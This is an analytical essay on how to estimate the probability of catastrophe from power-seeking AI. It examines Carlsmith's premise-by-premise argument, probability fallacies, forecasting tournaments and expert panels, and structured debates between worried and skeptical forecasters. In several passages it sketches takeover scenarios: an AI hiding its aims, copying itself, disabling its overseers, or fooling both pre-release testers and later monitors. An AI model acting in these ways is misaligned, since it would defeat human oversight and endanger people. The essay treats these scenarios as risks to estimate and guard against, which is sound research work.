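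At the other extreme, Nate Soares of MIRI used a three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He also expected AI to become dangerous more suddenly than Carlsmith did. Soares argued that an AI able to work out 90% of a design for deadly nanomachines would not have 90% of a weapon, so people might get little warning before one succeeded. Carlsmith replied that early planes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. If dangerous abilities also arrive in poor versions first, people have time to respond.

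The superforecasters thought the world was more likely to reach a dangerous position than Carlsmith did, but also much more likely to get out of it. Their median probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. Their written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where forecasters have less of a track record. He also regarded premise 6 as largely a question of ethics. But he reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less confident. That is the right way to treat a test, and someone defending a fixed conclusion would have been less likely to mention this reasoning.

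### Two opposite errors

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler claim it contains, although adding details can't make a story more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

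The same effect can make a story in which an AI hides its aims, copies itself and then disables its overseers seem more likely than it is. Putting a probability on each step is a good defense. If each of six steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story is only 26% likely. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument, which he said felt like "a very specific way things could go".

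The opposite error is to divide a claim into so many stages that it looks unlikely. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made his overall chance of winning about 2%. After Trump had done four of them, he had a 25% chance of managing the last two by Silver's estimates, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

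Yudkowsky's main complaint is that when people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each of three bad steps has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is 26%, the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, because once the first bad step has happened, you are probably in a careless world, and the other steps become more likely.

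He also argues that people avoid extreme probabilities. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance, the combined probability is 53%. Someone who says 80% for each step gets 26%, and the underestimate grows proportionally larger with more steps. This gives a motivated skeptic a reason to keep adding them.

Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, was unlikely to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and had wanted cryonics to work. He pointed out that people often multiply conditional probabilities to estimate how many potential customers will complete a series of steps, and that this works better there than guessing the total. The multiplication itself is valid, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the list of stages.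 Kaufman also noted that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

Some answers suggest that multiplying probabilities for Carlsmith's premises can give people a lower estimate than they would otherwise reach. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Of the 21 superforecasters who first answered alone, most gave an overall estimate that roughly matched the product of their own probabilities, so they had probably just multiplied. But one gave an overall estimate of 15% when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when the product was 0.007%. These two may have distrusted the multiplication or misunderstood a premise.

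When asked more directly how likely it is that losing control of artificial general intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if such intelligence exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median of 6%. Dividing their overall 1% by the 80% they gave premise 1 implies only about 1.3% for a similar question. The direct question allowed 130 more years and more kinds of catastrophe, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the number of stages.

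Carlsmith tried to correct for this problem with his three-premise version of the argument. He gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### Other routes to catastrophe

The 5% is also a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. Scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or someone might release one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

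If there were two other independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the total would rise from 5% to almost 11%. But a worried person can misuse this method as easily as a skeptic can misuse stages. Twenty independent routes at 3% each give a 46% chance of catastrophe, although none looks very likely. Several may also depend on the same event, such as the failure of one safety technique, so counting them as independent would exaggerate the danger.

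People worried about AI risk can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy, by listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist imagines that two dozen things change once people can no longer correct an AI, and argues that people won't solve every resulting problem on the first try. The other speaker asks whether this is similar to the fallacy. It would be if the pessimist treated the problems as unrelated, because engineers who solve most of them may have found a method that works on the rest.

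### What a single number hides

Two people can both say 5% and mean different things. One may think the danger is 5% whatever we find out about AI. The other may think there is a 90% chance that the danger is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, depending on some fact about AI that nobody knows yet. That also averages to about 5%, but the second person should be much keener to find out that fact.

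In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates makes this objection about conditional probabilities whose uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, but he preferred to show the whole range of possible values because "means are misleading" in such cases. The average may be enough to decide whether a precaution is worth taking today, but it is a poor summary of what you know and a poor guide to which research would change your mind.

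Thorstad has a more basic objection. According to Carlsmith, he doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate AI risk in a methodologically sound way, though he also now thinks his own estimate of 0.00002% was too high. Carlsmith replies to this kind of doubt that phrases such as "significant risk" are even vaguer, and that people's actions are bets about the future whether or not they state a number. That justifies giving a rough number, but it doesn't make the number reliable. An honest summary of Carlsmith's original estimate would be that the risk is about 5%, and that he could defend anything from 1% to 40%.

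### The skeptics' chain

Skeptics should have to write down their premises too. Suppose that companies have built the powerful systems Carlsmith describes, and that a skeptic says people will keep control of them. One way to set out this belief is as five steps, with invented probabilities that each assume the earlier steps went well:

1. Training gives the systems aims close to what their developers intended (90%).
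2. Tests expose any dangerous systems before release (80%).
3. Developers fix or withhold the systems that fail the tests (80%).
4. If a released system seeks power, people notice while they can still stop it (90%).
5. They stop it, and it stays stopped (90%).

If all five steps must hold, the chance that AI stays controllable is 47%. Lowering each step's probability by ten points gives 25%, and raising each by ten points, capped at 100%, gives 81%. A skeptic who wanted to be 95% sure that AI stays controllable would need to give each step a probability of about 99%.

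The skeptic can fairly object that we don't need all five. If training works, it matters less whether the tests do, and if the tests fail, people can still stop a released system. On this view, AI escapes control only if all three lines of defense fail: training, then testing and withholding, then noticing and stopping. Their chances of failing are 10%, 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), if the defenses are independent. The chance of losing control is therefore:

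0.10 × 0.36 × 0.19 = 0.007, or 0.7%

Here are the results of both methods, as the chance that AI stays controllable:

| | Ten points lower | As priced | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps must hold | 25% | 47% | 81% |
| Three independent defenses | 96% | 99.3% | 100% |

The 100% appears only because three of the steps reach the cap. Even so, the choice between the two methods matters far more than any ten-point change. Depending on the method, the same five numbers can make a skeptic look reckless or almost certainly right.

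The second method seems closer to how safety works, but it assumes that the defenses fail independently. An AI clever enough to fool its testers may also fool the people who monitor it after release. Suppose that once training has failed, testing and withholding work only 30% of the time, and noticing and stopping only 40%. The chance of losing control then rises from 0.7% to 4.2%. Treating connected defenses as independent is the mistake Yudkowsky described. It makes catastrophe look too unlikely, as treating connected steps as independent did in the example of the careful and careless worlds.

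### How to tune a chain

Explicit premises do make some kinds of rationalization harder, because a critic can't just say that the whole argument sounds like a religion, and an advocate can't answer every objection by moving to a different part of the case. Comparing estimates premise by premise, we can see that Thorstad and Carlsmith disagreed very little about whether the technology was possible, which is not obvious from their overall estimates.

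But a premise can still depend on an unstated assumption. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power. He examines the leading defenses and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version. In Carlsmith's chain, this dispute mostly falls under premise 3, which doesn't mention instrumental convergence. Two people who give that premise probabilities of 40% and 0.1% may be disagreeing about the theory of intelligent agents, the quality of future safety training, or both.

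Anyone can also tune the numbers. Raising the first five premises by 6 to 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, doubles Carlsmith's total. Setting the six premises at 50%, 70%, 20%, 45%, 15% and 90% cuts it below 0.5%. None of these figures would look strange on its own, and someone who started with the conclusion might not notice choosing them to fit it. Carlsmith warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it, and that he could only roughly correct for their influence. Multiplying six careful-looking numbers is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, whether the result is high or low.

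How people change their estimates later is better evidence. If the first two premises come true, anyone who accepts Carlsmith's original figures for the other four should move from 5% to about 10%. Someone who stays at 5% has lowered the probability of a later premise and should be able to say which one and why. Likewise, a skeptic who said 1% mainly because such systems seemed far off can't keep saying 1% once companies have built them, unless they have some new reason to be reassured.

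## A forecasting tournament and its first results

It will be decades before anyone can check an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, but a forecast of what AI will do next year can be checked soon. In 2022, a tournament collected both kinds of forecast from the same people. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group moved much after four months of discussion. AI has since progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. But that doesn't show that the more worried participants were right about the danger, because those who forecast best overall were about as worried as the rest.

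### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The organizers included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. (In their summary of the AI results, the institute and Rose Hadshar swap the two numbers, but their own table has answers from 88 superforecasters.)

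Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams argued and forecast again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In a fourth stage, everyone could revise their forecasts one last time.

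Paying people for accuracy is easy when the answer will come soon. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Prizes for good written explanations also gave them a reason to persuade each other.

These were the median answers about AI:

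| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither question covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so someone who mainly feared that outcome could have given low answers to both. The experts' 3% also comes from only 29 people. The superforecasters were less dismissive of AI risk than their forecasts suggest, since both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks.

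The experts were more pessimistic in general. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the study's lead author, puts the risk of extinction from any cause at 6% according to the experts and 1% according to the superforecasters. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This is a difficulty for the claim that clever reasoning explains belief in AI risk, because an ingenious argument about AI should not make anyone more afraid of nuclear war. Some of the worry probably comes from a general readiness to expect disaster, or from belonging to a community that studies all of these dangers.

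### Four months without agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If each group had thought the other was exactly as well informed as itself, a reasonable policy would have been to meet in the middle, for example at the geometric mean of the two odds. Odds of 0.0038 (for 0.38%) and 0.031 (for 3%) have a geometric mean of about 0.011, so both groups would have finished near 1.1%.

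In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. This would make the result less puzzling than if they had been weighing evidence like ideal Bayesians. Looking for confirmation carries less risk of embarrassment when forecasts won't be tested for decades. As support, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

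This is the tournament's most direct evidence of rationalization among people worried about AI, and it deserves some weight. But both findings also have explanations that don't involve rationalization. Someone who expects AI to be manageable for years and then very dangerous will make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. And people who find an argument convincing, whether or not it is sound, tend to expect it to convince others. The failure to change views also counts against the superforecasters, who kept theirs through months of discussion with specialists.

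The tournament's format may be partly to blame. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant said they spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities made people stubborn. A later eight-week debate among 22 participants gave the two sides a better chance to find the main points behind their disagreement.

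### Knowing what other people think

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. A skeptic could reasonably find this encouraging, because the institute and Hadshar mention evidence that people who score well on this measure also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts.

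They also explain why this result may mean little. The superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. And a person can know exactly what everyone believes and be wrong along with them. In 2022, knowing that superforecasters gave AI almost no chance of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 would not have helped anyone predict the medal.

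### Who took part, and how the organizers asked

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. So the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may reflect the communities they belong to as much as the difference between experts and generalists.

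About half of the experts (51%) also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusual. In their view, superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but an academic who spends months arguing with strangers about the end of the world may be exceptionally open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. A participant replied that they had stayed because they had promised to, believed in forecasting and wanted the money. The commenter's theory is plausible, but nobody measured the participants' personalities.

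The experts' estimate was not very far from the 5% median in Grace's much larger survey of AI researchers, who answered a broader question.

The institute also surveyed members of the public. Some answered questions about extinction in percentages and others in odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Those who used odds gave estimates about a million times lower, a change that would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million. The examples in the question may have contributed, because mentioning lightning strikes and lottery wins reminds people how small a probability can be. But the result suggests that many people who answer "2%" mean only "possible, but very unlikely", and would give a very different number for the same opinion if asked in another format. This is another reason to distrust the median of 15% that Rethink Priorities got from the American public.

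An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that a millionfold effect would still matter if it were much weaker. If switching to odds lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only 100, the estimate would be 0.03%, far below the figure the superforecasters gave in percentages.

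### The first 38 answers

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* announced scores for the 38 questions whose answers were known, out of 172. On AI, both groups had been too cautious. This is the probability they had given to what actually happened on four measures:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
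| MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favor the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters', but probably by much closer to 2.5 to 1 than 65 to 1. We would get the higher figure by multiplying the likelihood ratios for the four rows (2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7), which assumes the rows are independent. But they mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The lower figure comes from dividing the experts' average probability by the superforecasters'. Even the experts gave each of these results less than a 50% chance.

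The superforecasters could have anticipated this. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had commissioned forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2021. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls scoring the first year's results in the summer of 2022, while the tournament was under way, and finding that performance was in the far right tail of what forecasters had expected. Some tournament teams mentioned that progress had been faster than predicted. Others argued that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record, which is also true, but those forecasts had mostly been wrong by expecting too much too soon.

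According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. This counts in the specialists' favor, because people who reason well should be less surprised the second time, even if they missed the first surprise.

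On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

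Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the rule that current trends would continue.

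### Why accuracy doesn't pick a winner

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The more accurate participants should have been more worried about AI if good judgment led people to worry, and less worried if bad judgment did. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Superforecasters were no more accurate than experts on the scored questions, and the more accurate participants did not give lower estimates of the risk. Before the scoring, skeptics had argued that superforecasters have the best record of any human forecasters, so we should believe them rather than the experts. The post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* drew this conclusion from the tournament and said everyone should revise their views. A commenter objected that other excellent forecasters, such as the Samotsvety group, put the risk much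 higher, but the scoring results are a stronger objection.

The group more worried about AI forecast its progress better than the superforecasters did. The worried can now argue that the superforecasters missed this progress and so shouldn't reassure anyone about AI's dangers. This argument has some force, but it compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways. Among individuals, better forecasters were not more worried. However, the overall score combines questions about AI with others about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a connection between worry and skill at forecasting AI in particular.

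The lack of a correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction. Scores based on a few dozen questions depend heavily on luck. Suppose luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between forecasting skill and worry were 0.25. The correlation between scores and worry would then be only about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3), which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

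The people most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes can do little to show which side is right. The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would also be weak evidence. The AI experts put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people by then at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. If it doesn't happen, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 99.65% and the superforecasters 99.99%, a likelihood ratio of 0.997.

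Ordinary forecasting skill is also limited as a way to judge claims about unprecedented events. On many of the 38 questions, the right answer was that an unlikely event would not happen or that a slow trend would continue, which favors people who expect the world to carry on as usual. The same expectation would make them look right about AI catastrophe every year until one happened, if it ever did. Their good record would therefore look the same whether they are right or wrong about this risk.

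*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions. As with human forecasters, researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines on less traditional ones. AI forecasters could answer thousands of test questions cheaply, so we may learn this about them sooner than we learned it about people.

### A larger panel

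Since June 2025, the institute has also surveyed a larger group every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, which includes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. In the first three waves, the typical expert predicted much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. The four groups of experts mostly agreed with one another. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a significant difference, when chance would produce about 20. If working for an AI company distorts people's forecasts of progress, the effect was too small to show up clearly.

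In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the panel returned to one of its original questions, about AI's impact by 2040, nine months after first answering it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The shift was gradual, and it was about AI's impact rather than dates.

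The two groups differed little on dates. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to become reliable at eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

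Even these forecasts may have been cautious. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The most recent estimates of catastrophe come from Wave 9, in May and June 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists considered two versions of the world in 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The definition of a catastrophe was again the death of more than 10% of people within five years, so we can set the new medians beside the old ones:

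| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's experts give risk estimates roughly like those of the 2022 superforecasters when they assume slow progress, and roughly like those of the 2022 AI experts when they assume rapid progress. Even assuming rapid progress, they put the risk by 2100 slightly lower than the tournament's AI experts did with no assumption about speed. This supports the suspicion that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts, though opinion may also have changed in four years.

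In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about much the same thing.

The 2% and the 10% can't be combined into one overall risk without a forecast of how likely each world is, which the panel didn't give. In 2025, the institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the world in 2030. Someone nearly certain that 23% would choose it and someone whose best guess was 23% would both give the same answer, so the answer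 doesn't show how likely they think rapid progress is. The institute corrected its wording.

### Should the forecasters have become more worried?

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so we can ask how much that should have changed their estimates of the danger. A survey after the tournament makes a rough calculation possible. It asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, which here meant AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the world about as much. These are the medians, beside the same people's ordinary estimates of extinction by AI:

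| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 0.225% | 2% |
| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If we treat the risk without such AI as zero, the superforecasters' answers imply about a 22% chance of such AI arriving by 2070 (0.225 ÷ 1), and the experts' answers about 33% (2 ÷ 6). Medians don't combine exactly like this, but these estimates are close enough to show the size of the effect.

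In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it came, a 75% chance that it would come by 2065. That makes 60% by 2065. The definition is easier to meet than the old one, since it leaves out physical work, so 60% is a generous figure for 2070. Anyone who adopted it and kept their other beliefs should have moved as follows:

- A typical superforecaster should have gone from 0.225% to 0.6% (0.60 × 1%).
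- A typical AI expert should have gone from 2% to 3.6% (0.60 × 6%).

Both groups should have become more worried, the superforecasters by a larger factor. But the experts would still be six times as worried as the superforecasters, and that would remain true if both groups became certain that such AI was coming. The speed of AI progress was only a small part of their disagreement. The superforecasters' low numbers depended more on arguments about what would happen afterwards, for instance that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, that people would defend themselves, and that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Language models' performance on a mathematics test doesn't bear directly on those arguments.

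A superforecaster should perhaps update more than the calculation suggests. Someone who badly misjudged how fast AI would improve has some reason to doubt their other judgments about AI, including the 1% estimate. Being less sure of an estimate that close to zero usually means raising it. The experts have less room for this adjustment, but they were surprised too.

It is harder to say whether either group revised its view of the danger, because no public survey seems to have put the 2022 questions to the same people again after the results came in. The panel's forecasts are indirect evidence about superforecasters. In 2022 superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did. By 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than its experts, and had raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much. They also gave a 70% chance that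 AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. People defending a fixed belief that AI is overhyped would not have changed their forecasts in this way. But such an event is far less severe than extinction, so a superforecaster could expect it and still think that humanity is almost certainly safe.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favor the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, the ratio will be 0.92 (91 ÷ 99), which favors the superforecasters' view only very slightly.

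## Eight weeks of structured debate between the worried and the skeptical

After the 2022 tournament, some readers thought its two groups would have agreed more if they had talked properly. In April and May 2023, several of the same organizers tested this by giving eleven worried and eleven skeptical people eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could explain the other's arguments, and they disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century. But they found hardly any events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together.

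### How the collaboration worked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move them. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The worried were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Most of the worried were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by others in effective altruism. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is.

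An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. As in the tournament, losing control to AI did not count if most people survived.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if people became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts who were worried about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any similar skeptical reading for the worried participants,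 so if either side heard too little of the other's case, it was probably the worried side.

### Who moved, and why

Six of the worried lowered their estimates and none raised them, but few gave the skeptics' arguments as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six said this response, or the regulation they now expected, had reassured them, and one of the three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after shifting some of their worry to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, which fell outside the study's definition.

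Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher. Another had told a partner on a call that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that their forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. They were right to raise it, because someone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

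The worried group's median fell by 5 percentage points and the skeptics' rose by 0.02, but each change was a fifth of the group's starting median. The skeptics therefore look more stubborn only if you count percentage points. Much of the movement also came from the news rather than the debate.

The team later reported a second collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in Risk Analysis in December 2025. Long-term estimates hardly changed in that one either.

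### They understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap: the groups didn't understand each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters much more general than AI.

The organizers tested the first explanation by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. The worried gave nearly the same list when asked for the skeptics' case. The skeptics correctly reported that the worried thought progress was fast, alignment was technically hard, and companies had reasons to be careless. The main difference was that the skeptics counted caution about unlikely disasters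 among the best arguments for worry, while the worried rarely mentioned it.

This is good evidence against simple ignorance, though the organizers judged the similarity themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. It is weak evidence about rationalization, because someone who has spent years defending a conclusion will usually know the objections to it very well.

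### How to measure a crux

The groups and the organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, participants forecast the probability of a "yes" and what their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be after a yes. The organizers then calculated what that estimate would have to be after a no.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried person whose estimate is 25%. This person thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. After a no, it would be 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one:

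(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 1.2% + 23.8% = 25%

Their skeptical example starts at 1%. A yes, which again has a 20% chance, would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%:

(0.20 × 3.37%) + (0.80 × 0.41%) = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

If the average came to anything else, the person would be contradicting themselves.

The value of information measures how much the answer would teach someone on average. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and the value of information is the improvement they expect in that score from learning the answer. If p is the present estimate and q is the estimate after a particular answer, the improvement from that answer is:

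q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

For the worried person, using base-10 logarithms, this gives 0.054 after a yes and 0.0025 after a no, for a probability-weighted average of about 0.013. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244, so the question is worth about 5% as much. For the skeptic, the figure is about 9.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match the typical participant's most informative question, so even people's best cruxes left most of their uncertainty unresolved.

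An alarming event can still be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance.

These are the median answers to six of the questions. In each pair of columns, "chance" is the probability that the event happens by 2030, and "risk" is the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if it does.

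| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: risk | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
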